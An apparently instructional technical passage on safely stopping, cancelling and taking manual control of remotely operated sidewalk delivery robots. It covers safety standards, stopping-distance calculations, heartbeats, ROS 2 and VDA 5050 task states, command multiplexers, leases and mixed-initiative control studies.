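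A machine can have an emergency stop even when its operator controls it from a distance. Crane operators, among others, use wireless control stations, and IEC (2017) set requirements for these in IEC 62745. The standard distinguishes an emergency stop from a general safe stop and an automatic stop, and it applies in addition to the rules for the machine's electrical equipment.

A wireless stop can qualify if someone has verified that the entire chain, from the button through the radio link to the power cut, is reliable enough for the risk. The machine must also stop when it loses the signal, since a stop command can no longer reach it. Even a dedicated radio device may not meet the standard a project has chosen. Thiel and colleagues based their robot's development on ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, but could not find a remote stop system certified to it.

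Engineers could in principle apply the same approach to a mobile network. Safety-rated equipment at both ends would number and time every message, and the robot would stop if one was late, missing or corrupted. The network itself would not have to be trustworthy, because any failure would stop the robot. But the robot would also stop at every gap in coverage, even in the middle of a road. This is a poor trade-off for a fleet on public mobile networks, so it is best to label and document the office button as an on-screen stop and provide protection that does not depend on it.

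### The standards for mobile robots

Warehouse robots have more specific rules. ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) covers driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. It has separate requirements for normal, operational and emergency stops. It also covers braking, overspeed detection, automatic restarts and the detection of people in the robot's path, along with tests to verify the safety measures. One annex sets out how a site must prepare the area where the robots operate. The standard is due for revision.

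The American standard ANSI/A3 R15.08 also covers industrial mobile robots. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the company that installs it as part of a working system. Both parts require a risk assessment, and protective and emergency stops are among the measures for reducing the risks.

Designers of sidewalk robots cannot simply adopt either standard. ISO 3691-4 excludes remotely controlled trucks and the additional hazards of operating in public zones or on public roads. A delivery company also cannot prepare a sidewalk the way a warehouse owner prepares an aisle, by keeping out children, marking lanes and repairing the floor. The requirement to detect people in the path is still a sensible starting point, and arguably matters more where those people are untrained.

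Thiel and colleagues followed car safety standards for the Hamburg robot, on the advice of the testing organisation TÜV Nord. They acknowledge that these standards were not developed for sidewalk robots and leave room for interpretation. A company's claim that its delivery robot "meets the standard" is therefore of little use unless the company names the standard and says which parts it applied.

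### How far the robot travels before it stops

Even if every link in the chain works, the stop takes time. The distance the robot covers between a hazard appearing and the wheels coming to rest is

*d* = *vT* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is the speed in metres per second, *T* is the total delay in seconds and *a* is the deceleration in metres per second squared. The first part is the distance covered before braking begins, and the second is the braking distance.

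If video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes 1.0 second to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the robot, the total delay is 1.3 seconds. The table compares the example robot with one travelling at 32 km/h on a road. Both brake at 2 m/s².

| Part of the stop | At 6 km/h | At 32 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Video delay, 0.2 s | 0.33 m | 1.78 m |
| Operator's reaction, 1.0 s | 1.67 m | 8.89 m |
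| Command delay, 0.1 s | 0.17 m | 0.89 m |
| Braking | 0.69 m | 19.75 m |
| Total | about 2.9 m | about 31 m |

The faster robot travels at just over five times the speed but needs nearly eleven times the distance to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Speed also affects which improvements are worthwhile. Braking at 3.5 m/s² would shorten the slow robot's stopping distance by 30 cm and the fast one's by 8.5 metres. Three quarters of the slow robot's distance comes from delay, mostly the operator's.

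A one-second reaction time is realistic for an operator who is already watching the right robot and is ready to press the button, but too short for one who has just opened the camera. With a reaction time of three seconds, the totals rise to 6.2 metres and 49 metres.

The network delays are also assumptions, and they vary by place and time of day. In *Navigating the Last Mile*, one interviewee attributed delay to network load and to the distance between the control centre and the robots. The researchers add that some companies have put their control centres in a different country, which can save money but may lengthen the delay. The interviewees gave no measurements, so a company has to measure delay on its own routes. It should look at the slowest few per cent of messages as well as the average, since an emergency may happen when the network is slow. The operator also needs to know when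 the network is slow. Fabian and von Stryk show the frame rate and delay in the corner of each camera view, which lets the operator judge how old the picture is.

The calculation shows that a remote operator cannot stop the robot in time when a hazard suddenly appears close to it. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 1.5 metres ahead of the example robot, even an alert operator with a good connection needs almost twice that distance to stop it. To stop within one metre with the same delays, the robot would have to travel at no more than about 2.4 km/h. Onboard sensors that start the brakes within 0.2 seconds could stop it in about one metre at its full 6 km/h. The robot therefore has to handle these hazards itself, as well as anything that happens when nobody is watching or the connection is down.

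Onboard protection would still need 21.5 metres to stop a robot travelling at 32 km/h, so it helps only if the sensors can reliably detect a person at that range. Sensors also miss some hazards. The Hamburg robot detected obstacles by their height above the ground and could not see a downward step, such as the edge of a kerb, from above. An operator might notice such an edge five or six metres ahead and stop the robot in time. Remote stopping is useful for problems that develop over several seconds, such as a robot heading slowly towards wet concrete.

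Onboard protection should stay active when a person is driving, because an operator steering through delayed video needs the robot's obstacle sensors at least as much as the software does. *A Safeguarded Teleoperation Controller* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2001) describes a robot controller that included safeguarding and could support anything from direct steering to supervision.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

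A robot has to infer that its connection has failed from the absence of messages, because no message can reach it over a failed connection. The operator's station therefore sends it a regular signal, called a heartbeat, for example ten times a second. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the robot treats the connection as lost.

With a timeout of 0.5 seconds, the example robot travels about 0.8 metres before it reacts, and another 0.7 metres while braking. A robot at 32 km/h would travel 4.4 metres before braking began. A shorter timeout reduces this distance but causes more false stops, in which the robot halts because of a brief interruption that would have ended by itself.

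If the station sends ten heartbeats a second and the network loses 5% of them at random, a robot that stops after three missed heartbeats in a row (about 0.3 seconds) would make about four false stops an hour. One that waits for five (about 0.5 seconds) would make about one every 90 hours. The extra 0.2 seconds adds 33 cm of travel but prevents all but one in 400 false stops.

On real networks, however, losses come in clusters. A robot passing behind a tall building may miss eight heartbeats in a row and stop even with a timeout of 0.5 seconds. Before choosing a timeout, a company should record how long the gaps on its own routes last. If most are shorter than 0.4 seconds and the rest last for minutes, 0.5 seconds is a good choice. If many last between one and two seconds, no single timeout will work well, and the robot could instead slow down after 0.3 seconds and stop only if the gap continues.

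The right timeout also depends on whether an operator or the software is steering. If an operator is steering when the link fails, nobody is in control, so the robot should brake within a fraction of a second. If the software is steering, the robot can continue for longer without the operator. A timeout of 30 seconds would let the example robot travel 50 metres unsupervised, which may be acceptable on a wide, empty pavement if its sensors are working. During that time, the robot should not start anything that might need an operator's help, such as crossing a road.

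A heartbeat proves only that the program sending it is running. If a separate process sends it, it may continue after the operator's screen has frozen, so it should come from the program that handles the stop button. It also doesn't show whether the operator is still paying attention. For manual driving, the Hamburg robot's hand controller has a dead man's switch, a button the operator must hold down to keep the robot moving. When the operator releases it, the robot brakes at 3.5 m/s². A remote driving station can use the same device, although the release signal, or the loss of the "held down" signal, still takes time to reach the robot.

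The robot should also send heartbeats to the operator's screen. If they stop, the screen should cover the frozen picture with a message such as "Connection lost 4 seconds ago", so that nobody mistakes the picture for live video.

Reconnection can also be dangerous. If an operator presses "forward" three times while the connection is down, the network may deliver all three commands at once when it recovers. Each command should carry the time it was sent, and the robot should discard old ones. IEC 62745 defines a "neutral frame", a message that keeps the link alive without activating anything hazardous, to prevent dangerous movement when communication starts or resumes. A robot that has halted after losing its connection should therefore stay where it is until the operator has seen live video and deliberately pressed resume.

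### Where stopping is itself dangerous

On a pavement, halting is usually the right response to a fault. The robot may annoy pedestrians or block a wheelchair, but it is no longer moving towards anyone. A robot that halts in the middle of a road becomes an obstacle that drivers may not expect, and if the connection has failed, the operator cannot move it. The designer's main options for a safe state are halting at once, carrying on to the far kerb, or returning to the near one.

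Halting needs the fewest working parts, so it is the only choice for a robot that can no longer sense its surroundings or control its wheels. However, if a field crew takes 15 minutes to arrive, the robot may stand in traffic for that long.

If the robot's sensors, steering and motors still work, it can finish crossing the road in a few seconds. Drivers who have watched it set off will probably expect it to continue. Returning makes sense just after it has left the kerb, but the robot has to brake, reverse and perhaps move towards people who have stepped into the space behind it.

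Suppose that the example robot is 0.7 metres long and is crossing a road seven metres wide. If it can reverse at its full 6 km/h, going back is quicker than carrying on only while its front is less than about 2.5 metres into the road. If it reverses at a more cautious 0.5 metres per second, the limit falls to about 0.9 metres. Carrying on is therefore quicker for most of the crossing, provided that nothing is blocking the far kerb.

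The cause of the stop matters as well as the place. The following table gives a reasonable set of defaults for a road crossing.

| What has happened | Response on the crossing |
|---|---|
| A person or vehicle is close ahead | Halt at once; leave the road when the way is clear |
| The connection has failed while the software is driving | Carry on to the far kerb, or return if the robot has barely left the near one; then wait |
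| The connection has failed while an operator is driving | Brake; let the software leave the road only if it can handle that crossing alone |
| The obstacle sensors or positioning have failed | Halt with warning lights on; the operator drives the robot clear by video |
| The motors or brakes have failed | Stop by any means that still works; warn traffic and send a crew |
| The operator has pressed the on-screen stop | Halt at once and offer "Clear crossing" beside the live picture |
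| Someone has pressed the emergency stop on the robot | Halt and stay halted until someone resets it at the robot |

The hardest case is a lost connection while an operator is remotely driving the robot across a road. If the operator took over because the software could not judge the traffic, letting the software finish the crossing could be worse than stopping. If the law required a person to drive but the software can manage the crossing, it is probably safer for the robot to continue off the road. The robot needs to store the reason for remote driving before it enters the road, because nobody can send it after the connection fails.

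It is better for an emergency stop button on the robot to halt it than to make it clear the crossing, because whoever presses the button may be freeing a child's foot from under a wheel. ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to start other actions, such as reversing, where they reduce the risk of harm, but it does not set out how to design them. The operator in the office has a different view of the scene and may need to move the robot out of a lorry's path, so the office needs a command to clear the crossing as well as one to stop.

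The same choice is more serious on a rail track, because a train cannot steer around the robot. At 80 km/h, a train braking at 1 m/s² needs almost 250 metres to stop, not counting the driver's reaction time. Small wheels can also catch in the gap beside a rail. The robot should therefore stop on the track only as a last resort, when it cannot move or would hit someone if it did. The control centre should have the railway's emergency number on the screen, since moving the robot may take longer than stopping the trains.

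The best time to deal with these cases is before the robot leaves the kerb. It should enter a road or track only if it has enough battery power, its sensors are working, and the far side has free space for its whole length. If it might need an operator on the way across, the connection should also have been steady for some time. *Navigating the Last Mile* includes a suggestion that route planning take account of the load on the mobile network, which would help robots avoid crossings with poor connections. Where a railway crossing cannot reliably meet these conditions, the robot should take a longer route over a bridge, or the company should not deliver to the other side.

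## Pausing, cancelling and aborting a task in software

Stopping a robot and ending its task are separate operations. A robot that has stopped partway through a delivery may start moving again without a command from an operator. A speed reading of "0 km/h" shows only that the robot has stopped, so an operator can't rely on it alone to tell a builder that it is safe to free a trapped wheel.

A robot can stand still during a task for many ordinary reasons, as VDA 5050 shows for warehouse fleets. VDA 5050 is an interface through which a central program, called fleet control, gives orders to robots from different manufacturers. The German associations of carmakers and machine builders publish it as a voluntary recommendation. The current version, 3.0.0, is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). According to VDA's announcement (2026), it is the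 first version to take account of robots that plan their own paths, as sidewalk robots do. However, it is meant for transport inside factories and warehouses and is not a safety standard.

Under VDA 5050, fleet control releases the route in stretches. The robot stops at the end of a released stretch and waits until fleet control releases the next one. It may also wait for a trigger, such as someone pressing a button after loading it. If a person steps into its safety zone while it is picking up a load, it pauses and resumes once they have moved away. The robot must never clear its order because of an error, however serious, so that fleet control can decide what happens next.

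The screen must therefore show motion and task separately, for example "Standing still" above "Delivery 4127 active, continues when the path is clear". VDA also distinguishes driving, in which the whole robot travels or turns, from moving, which includes motion of any part of the robot. A delivery robot with stationary wheels may still be closing its lid on someone's hand, so the screen should show the lid's status on a separate line.

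### The six states of a ROS 2 action

In ROS 2, the current generation of the ROS robot software, a long-running task is called an action. One program, the client, sends a goal such as "drive to 14 Mill Lane", and another, the server, carries it out. In the design document by Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019), the server reports progress as it works and a result when it finishes, and the client can ask it to cancel the goal before then. On a delivery robot, the client might be the program that manages the delivery and the server the one that navigates.

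A goal that the server has accepted is always in one of six states, which ROS's *GoalStatus* defines.

| State | Meaning | Is the task over? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The server has taken the goal but not started on it | No |
| Executing | The server is working on it | No |
| Canceling | The client has asked to cancel, and the server has agreed | No |
| Succeeded | The server achieved the goal | Yes |
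| Canceled | The goal ended after a request from outside | Yes |
| Aborted | The server ended the goal without a request from outside | Yes |

Operators use "abort" differently from the last row. When an operator presses "Abort task", the request comes from outside the robot's software, so the ROS 2 log should record the goal as "canceled". If the log has "aborted", the robot's own software stopped the task before completing it.

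The server may also abort a goal when nothing is broken. In ROS 1, *GoalStatus* defined "aborted" as ended by the server "due to some failure", but the ROS 2 definition no longer mentions failure. In the ROS 2 beginners' tutorial *Understanding actions*, the user tells a simulated turtle to turn one way and then, before it has finished, another way. The server aborts the first turn because a second goal has arrived. A company that counts "aborted" goals as breakdowns, or as operators' orders, will get the wrong number. The operator's screen should translate the states into phrases such as "Ended by Priya" and "Ended by robot: no route found".

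According to the same tutorial, other servers may reject the second goal or queue it, so sending a new destination does not reliably cancel the old one. A VDA 5050 robot rejects a new order while another is active and carries on with the first.

ROS 2 actions have no paused state, so developers have to build pausing themselves. For example, the delivery program can store the destination, cancel the navigation goal and send the goal again when the operator presses resume. During the pause, the last entry in the navigation log is "canceled", although the delivery itself has not been cancelled.

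### What "canceling" leaves to the developer

ROS's *CancelGoal* lists four possible answers to a client's cancel request: no error (0), request rejected (1), unknown goal (2), or goal already ended (3). An answer of 0 means only that at least one goal has entered the canceling state. Biggs and colleagues explain that the reply names the goals the server will attempt to cancel, and that the client learns from the later status and result whether the server succeeded.

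A ROS 2 action server can run clean-up code before it reports a goal as canceled, but ROS 2 does not provide that code. In a forum thread, *What does "ACCEPTED" and "CANCELING" states do in the action state machine?*, a developer quotes the design document's remark that the canceling state is useful for "clean up" and asks where the clean-up code should go. The only reply directs the developer to another website. On a delivery robot, this code determines whether the lid is locked after a cancellation and whether anyone knows that a meal is still inside.

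If an action cannot be interrupted, a ROS 2 action server can reject the cancel request, or accept it but still finish the action. A goal in the canceling state can therefore still end as succeeded, for example when the customer already has the meal.

### Cancelling in VDA 5050 and Open-RMF

Under VDA 5050, when fleet control sends the command cancelOrder, a robot that plans its own path must stop as soon as possible, while one that follows fixed lines may continue to the next point on its route. The robot drops any actions it has not started. It breaks off running actions, except those the manufacturer has marked as impossible to cancel, which it must finish. cancelOrder has the status "running" until everything has ended.

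Suppose a lid takes four seconds to close and the manufacturer has marked closing as impossible to cancel. An operator who cancels one second after it starts will wait three more seconds for confirmation. The wait is reasonable because rain or hands can get in through a half-open lid. But this restriction should apply only to orders from fleet control. The robot's own sensors must still be able to stop the lid if it touches a finger.

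In VDA 5050, startPause pauses a robot but keeps its order, and stopPause resumes the order. Actions that can't be paused carry on. VDA 5050 also lets a company configure stopPause to restart robots that someone halted with a button on the machine. This may be convenient in a warehouse, but a delivery company should leave it switched off, because on a pavement it would let an office restart a robot that a bystander had just stopped.

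Open-RMF, an open-source system for coordinating fleets from several manufacturers, has separate commands for cancelling and killing a task. Cancelling tells the robot to abandon the task and unload anything it is still carrying for it, which may take extra steps. Killing returns the robot to a safe idle state as soon as possible, even if it is still loaded. These commands are close to what operators mean by "cancel" and "abort".

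| | ROS 2 actions | VDA 5050 | Open-RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | None built in | startPause and stopPause | Interrupt and resume |
| Orderly end | Cancel request, with clean-up by the server | cancelOrder | Cancel, with extra steps if needed |
| Immediate end | No separate command | No separate command | Kill |
| Action that cannot be interrupted | Server refuses, or accepts and finishes it | Robot finishes it; cancelOrder stays "running" | Depends on how the developer wrote the task |
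| Record afterwards | "Canceled" | Unfinished actions "failed"; cancelOrder "finished" | "Canceled" or "killed" |

The bottom row matters for log analysis because a successful cancellation in VDA 5050 leaves actions marked "failed", and only the accompanying cancelOrder distinguishes them from real faults.

### A cancellation in tenths of a second

In the following trace, the example robot travels at 6 km/h with a network delay of 0.1 seconds in each direction. It takes 0.05 seconds to accept the request and then brakes gently, at 1 m/s², because cancelling is not meant for emergencies. Its clean-up, checking the lid lock and saving a record, takes half a second.

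| Time | Event | Distance since the press | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | Operator presses "Cancel delivery" | 0 m | "Cancel requested" |
| 0.10 s | Request reaches the robot | 0.17 m | |
| 0.15 s | Robot accepts and starts to brake | 0.25 m | |
| 0.25 s | Acceptance reaches the office | 0.41 m | "Cancel accepted, robot slowing" |
| 1.82 s | Wheels reach zero speed | 1.64 m | |
| 1.92 s | Report of zero speed reaches the office | 1.64 m | "Standing still, task closing" |
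| 2.32 s | Robot finishes its clean-up and ends the task | 1.64 m | |
| 2.42 s | Result reaches the office | 1.64 m | "Delivery cancelled, meal on board" |

If the screen changed to "Cancelled" as soon as the request was accepted, it would be wrong for more than two seconds. The robot would still be moving for most of that time and would travel another 1.2 metres. Each step therefore needs its own message, as with an on-screen stop, and a cancellation needs one more for the end of the task. "Standing still" and the end-of-task message can't replace each other, because if the robot is already stopped at a kerb when the operator presses the button, "Standing still" appears at once while the task is still live.

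In the trace, every message arrives. VDA 5050 uses best-effort delivery for orders, cancellations and status reports, so the network may lose a message and nothing automatically resends it. VDA calls cancellation unreliable for this reason. If the robot loses its connection, it continues to the end of the stretch that fleet control has released. With 60 metres released, the example robot could travel for 36 seconds after the operator pressed cancel. With 10 metres, it would stop within six seconds, but it would also halt more often when the next stretch arrived late.

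The operator's station should repeat the request until it receives an acceptance, and if none arrives within about a second, the screen should change to "No answer from robot". If a status report is lost, the robot has stopped but the screen doesn't show it. VDA 5050 robots send their status when something changes and otherwise at least every 30 seconds, so the station should ask for a new report instead of waiting for the next one.

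An office computer that reconnects after an outage also needs to find out how the task ended. Biggs and colleagues recommend that a ROS 2 server store each result for a configurable time. If a developer sets that time to zero, the server discards the result as soon as it answers any waiting requests. A robot on a patchy mobile network should keep each result for longer than the longest likely outage.

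### When the task finishes first

Suppose a customer takes the meal and shuts the lid, and the robot records the delivery as succeeded. The report takes 0.1 seconds to reach the office. An operator who still sees "Delivering" presses cancel 0.05 seconds after the task ends. The request also takes 0.1 seconds to travel, so it reaches the robot 0.15 seconds after the task ended.

Engineers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. ROS 2 returns answer 3, "goal already ended", and leaves the goal marked as succeeded. A VDA 5050 robot marks the cancelOrder as failed and adds a warning that it has no order to cancel. Neither message should appear on the operator's screen in that form, since "Cancel failed" suggests that the robot is disobeying. A much better message is "Not cancelled: customer collected the meal at 12:41".

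The operator's reaction time makes the race more common than it would be with a network delay of a tenth of a second alone. If the operator needs one second to react and press, and the network adds a tenth of a second in each direction, the operator cannot take into account a task that ends within the 1.2 seconds before the request arrives.

The problem is more harmful when fleet control has already sent the next order, because a request to cancel whatever the robot is doing then cancels a second customer's delivery. To prevent this, the station should attach the number of the delivery that was on the screen when the operator pressed the button. VDA 5050 makes this number optional, but if it is included and does not match the active order, the robot refuses to cancel. In ROS 2, a cancel request with neither a goal number nor a time cancels every goal the server has.

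The number also makes repeated presses harmless. If the operator presses the button several times or the station resends the request, every copy refers to the same delivery, which can be cancelled only once. Later copies may produce a warning that there is nothing to cancel, but the screen can ignore that warning if the robot has already confirmed the cancellation.

### The meal, the lid, the customer and the next order

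After a cancellation, a VDA 5050 robot is idle and ready for new orders. It may still be carrying a load, and it is not necessarily safe to approach, because fleet control could give it a new order while a builder is kneeling beside it. The operator therefore needs a separate hold setting that keeps the robot from accepting any order that would move it until the operator releases the hold.

When a delivery is cancelled, the meal stays on board, and the software has to record this. ROS 2 lets developers put their own data in an action's result, so a cancelled delivery could return whether the compartment is full, whether the lid is locked, where the robot is, and whether it has finished its clean-up. If the result doesn't include whether the compartment is full, fleet control may send a robot that is still carrying a meal to collect another customer's order.

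If the lid is shut, the robot should lock it, and the customer's code should stop working. If the lid is open, someone may have a hand in the compartment, so the robot should stay where it is, ask the person to close the lid, and alert the operator if nobody does.

The system should tell the customer about a cancellation only after the robot has reported the task as cancelled. If it sends the message when the operator presses the button, the robot may still deliver the meal before the cancellation takes effect, and the customer will receive both the meal and a refund.

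In the command table for the blocked pavement, the operator has five seconds to undo a cancellation, but a cancelled goal in ROS 2 is final, and a VDA 5050 robot accepts no further updates to a cancelled order. The simplest solution is for the button to pause the robot immediately and send the cancel request five seconds later. The operator can then undo the cancellation by resuming the task, and the robot still stops just as promptly. If the connection fails during the five seconds, the robot remains safely paused with the meal on board.

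Any movement after the cancellation needs a new order with a new number. This includes the trip back to the restaurant, even though the operator already approved that trip by pressing "Cancel delivery". Fleet control can prepare the return order at once but should send it only when the old task has ended, the lid is locked and there is no hold on the robot. An abort doesn't include a return trip, so the operator has to give the new order. The order must start from where the robot actually is. Under VDA, fleet control can use either the robot's current position or the last point it passed, with a tolerance wide enough to include the robot.

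### Tasks that come back

In one confusing failure, a robot accepts a cancellation, stops, and sets off again a second later for the same address. This usually means the operator's request cancelled only the lowest level of the task. The navigation program drops its goal, but the delivery program above it detects that the robot has not arrived and resends the destination. The log then shows a new goal number with the old destination and no operator's name.

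Developers build such retries on purpose. *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2024) describes a humanoid robot whose top-level program repeats a set of actions or changes strategy after a failed attempt at a door. Retrying makes sense when a hand slips off a door handle, but a program that retries a cancelled delivery overrides the operator. VDA 5050 makes this mistake easier, because a program that checks only the actions reads "failed" whether they went wrong or the operator cancelled the delivery.

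The remedy is to cancel the delivery in the top-level program, which then cancels everything below it. A second barrier is also worthwhile. The system by Sriganesh and colleagues has a single gate in front of the navigation software, which lets through targets only from the program that matches the robot's current mode. They built it to prevent conflicting commands, but it would also block reissued goals if it closed on every cancellation and opened only for a new order number.

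A restart can have the same effect. Another team in the Subterranean Challenge automatically restarted failed programs from their last safe state, and Sriganesh and colleagues concluded that their own design had to prevent restarts from sending conflicting commands. If a delivery program saved its state ten seconds ago and the operator cancelled five seconds ago, restarting from that saved state resumes the cancelled delivery. The program should therefore save the cancellation before reporting it as accepted.

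Sometimes a cancelled task comes back on another robot. This happens when the operator cancels the robot's task but the customer's order stays open in the ordering system, so the fleet manager, the software that assigns tasks to robots, assigns it again. The operator may see a second robot heading to the restaurant or a new task number for the same customer. Reassignment is right when the first robot has broken down and the customer still wants the food. The screen should therefore offer two commands: "Cancel delivery", which also closes the customer's order, and "Take robot off this delivery", which leaves the order open for another robot.

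When a screen reports success too early, the fault is harder to notice because on a fast network the report is nearly always right. The mistake even appears in documentation from MathWorks, the company that makes the MATLAB programming software. One example program prints that a goal "is cancelled with return code 0", though in ROS 2 that code means only that the goal is canceling. For another MathWorks tool, code 0 means that the client has sent the request, so a programmer who assumes that 0 means success could display "Cancelled" before the robot has received anything. A tester can check for this fault in a minute by disconnecting a test robot from the network and pressing cancel. If the screen then shows anything other than "Cancel requested" or "No answer from robot", it has the fault.

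## Taking over manual control and handing it back

The operator can still drive a robot manually when it has to move but its software cannot find a way and a drawn path does not help. A failed takeover can leave the robot with two drivers at the same time or no driver at all.

### The steps of a takeover

| Step | What happens | What the screen must show |
|---|---|---|
| Request or decision | The robot asks for help, or the operator decides to step in | Which robot, what the problem is, whether it is moving |
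| Picture of the situation | The operator looks through all the cameras | Live video and its delay, the planned path, a replay of the last few seconds |
| Claim | The operator presses "Take over"; the robot halts and shuts out its own driving software | "Requesting control", and the name of anyone who already has it |
| Confirmation | The robot reports its new control owner | "You are driving", but only once that report arrives |
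| Driving | The operator steers | Speed and speed limit, the robot's width drawn on the video, any direction the sensors block |
| Handback | The operator stops the robot and returns control | Position and route checks, the path it will take, then "Software driving" |

The operator should look at the robot's situation before claiming control. A robot that has asked for help is usually standing still, so waiting a few more seconds does little harm. If it is moving towards something, the operator should press stop first, which doesn't require a takeover. The replay is for operators who have just switched from another robot and don't know how this one got stuck.

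The robot should ignore the steering stick until the confirmation arrives and the stick has returned to its centre. Otherwise, an operator who is already pushing the stick forward would make the robot lurch when control changes.

People take over for many reasons besides breakdowns. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues, 2021), 20 people steered a telepresence robot, a video screen on wheels, through a mock-up of a home. In some trials they could send it to a place on a map and switch to manual driving at any time. Twelve of them switched, some because the robot was stuck or they had given it the wrong instruction, and others because they disliked where it had parked, feared a collision or could not tell what it was doing. A screen that shows the planned path and the reason for a halt might prevent some of these takeovers.

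Personal habit also affects how often operators switch control. *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-based Control* (Chiou, 2017) reports that one operator switched 37 times in a single run because he thought he could take sharp corners better than the robot. A company that counts takeovers to measure how well its software drives should therefore record the reason for each one.

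### Whose commands reach the wheels

Several programs on a robot may send driving commands at once, including the navigation software and the program that receives the operator's steering. In ROS, each command is a message with a forward speed and a turning rate. PAL Robotics' *twist_mux* describes a multiplexer that passes on messages from only one source. It selects the source based on its priority, whether its messages are recent enough, and whether a lock blocks it.

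ROS Index's *twist_mux_controller* documents a related package whose sample settings give manual driving a priority of 100 and autonomous driving a priority of 10, both with a timeout of 0.2 seconds. With these settings, the operator takes over just by sending a steering command, and the autonomous software regains control 0.2 seconds after the operator's messages stop. *cmd_vel_mux Documentation* (Santos Simon, 2014) describes an older multiplexer that also releases a source when it stops sending messages.

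Returning control to the autonomous source whenever manual commands stop is convenient in a laboratory but dangerous on a street. If the mobile network drops out for 0.3 seconds, the robot resumes autonomous driving and may set off along the route that the operator took over to avoid. The same thing happens if the operator lets go of the stick to think and the steering program sends nothing while the stick is centred. A takeover should therefore also lock out the autonomous source until someone deliberately resumes it. If the operator's messages stop during the lockout, no commands reach the motor controller, so it must brake by itself.

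The priorities are numbers in a settings file, so someone can reverse them by mistake. ROS Index's *twist_mux* lists warnings about priorities that the developers added in February 2026. A tester should still check, with the wheels off the ground, that the operator's command takes priority.

A priority list ranks command sources, so it cannot settle a conflict between two people using the same source. Suppose two operators, Priya and Tom, both open the same robot's controls and send commands through the same "manual" source. Priya drives forward at 0.5 metres per second while Tom, who thinks the robot should wait, sends a speed of zero. If each station sends 20 messages a second, the robot receives the two commands in turn and jerks or crawls. Each operator sees a robot that does not respond properly and may push the stick harder.

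### Leases

Exclusive control rights prevent two programs from commanding a robot at the same time. Spot, a four-legged robot from the US company Boston Dynamics, uses a lease, which is a temporary right to command the robot. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, a program sends its lease with each command and regularly signals that it is still using the lease. If those signals stop for long enough, the lease becomes "stale" and another program can acquire it. A program that has finished should return the lease at once.

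In the Carnegie Mellon system, only the holder of the lock can release it, so if the holder's computer crashes, nobody else can drive the robot. A lease that expires solves this problem. But when a human driver's lease expires, the robot should stand still until another person takes control or deliberately lets the software resume.

Programmers use similar words for different ways of getting a lease. In the sample code in Osedea's *commanding spot sdk*, an attempt to acquire a lease may fail if another program is in control. In a Spot plug-in from DroneDeploy, "acquire" takes the lease by force, and another program can take it back the same way. A tutorial by UW Robot Learning (2021) calls the forced version "take" and equates it with "hijack" in Spot's driving interface. Labels such as "Ask Priya for control" and "Take control from Priya" would make the difference clear on an operator's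 screen.

Forced transfer is necessary when the person driving has left the desk or fallen ill. The robot should halt first, and the previous driver's screen should immediately show who has taken over. Without that notice, the previous driver may keep steering and conclude that the connection has failed. Only a person should be able to force a transfer, because if two programs each took control back automatically whenever they lost it, control would keep switching between them.

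Like the lock, a lease should limit who can drive the robot but not who can stop it. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* treats acquiring the lease and maintaining the software stop as separate steps.

### Enabling switches

An enabling switch, such as the Hamburg robot's dead man's switch, lets the robot move only while the operator holds it. Holding the switch allows the steering stick to work but does not itself start the robot. Similarly, the robot in the telepresence experiment drove while the person held the mouse button down over the video, and slowed to a stop after they let go.

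Handheld controllers for industrial robot arms commonly have a three-position enabling switch, which lets the arm move only while the switch is in the middle position. The arm stops if the person lets go, and also if they squeeze hard, because a frightened person may clench their hand. An office can get part of this protection by using the trigger on a game controller, so that the robot stops when the operator releases it. At 0.5 metres per second, with a command delay of 0.1 seconds and gentle braking at 1 m/s², the robot travels about 18 cm after the release.

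An operator can defeat a hold-to-run switch with a rubber band, and holding the switch does not prove that the operator is looking at the right screen. Releasing the switch should stop the robot but leave the operator in control. If releasing it also returned control to the software, an operator who let go in alarm would start the robot moving again.

### When the software can take control back

In some designs, either the operator or the software can take control from the other. Researchers call this mixed initiative. This lets the software step in when the operator is busy, ill or out of contact, but it is hard to tell when an operator who seems to be making no progress needs help.

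Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*, describe an early example from the Idaho National Laboratory in the United States. Their robot automatically tried to free itself when it seemed stuck, and video from a preliminary experiment showed that this could cause a "fight for control" with the operator. They changed the software so that the robot asked permission first.

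Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, tested a system in which a person and a program could each switch between manual and autonomous driving. The program compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an idealised planner considered possible. It smoothed the difference using

*E*ₜ = 0.06 *e*ₜ + 0.94 *E*ₜ₋₁

where *e*ₜ is the latest difference and *E*ₜ is the running value. Brief hesitations therefore had little effect. When the running value reached roughly 0.07 metres per second, the program switched control, unless the robot was reversing. The researchers derived the threshold from earlier trials, in which only the operators could switch.

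In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. At certain points the researchers added noise to the robot's laser readings or gave the operators picture puzzles and told them to prioritize the puzzles. In the second, 12 people drove a real robot through a university building. They looked for hazard signs and stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims, and marked them on a floor plan. A box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office.

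| Average per run | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time, operator always drives | Not in this experiment | 366 s |
| Time, only the operator can switch | 419 s | 328 s |
| Time, both can switch | 374 s | 350 s |
| Time, only the program can switch | 392 s | Not in this experiment |
| Switches, only the operator can switch | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| Switches, both can switch | 13.6, of which 1.3 by the program | 15.1, of which 3.4 by the program |

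In simulation, the shared system was faster than switching alone, and people found it less demanding. But the same people had tested switching alone seven months earlier in the same maze, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The second experiment was a fairer comparison because it varied the order of the conditions. In that experiment, people were significantly faster when they could switch for themselves than when they always drove. The shared system did not differ significantly from either.

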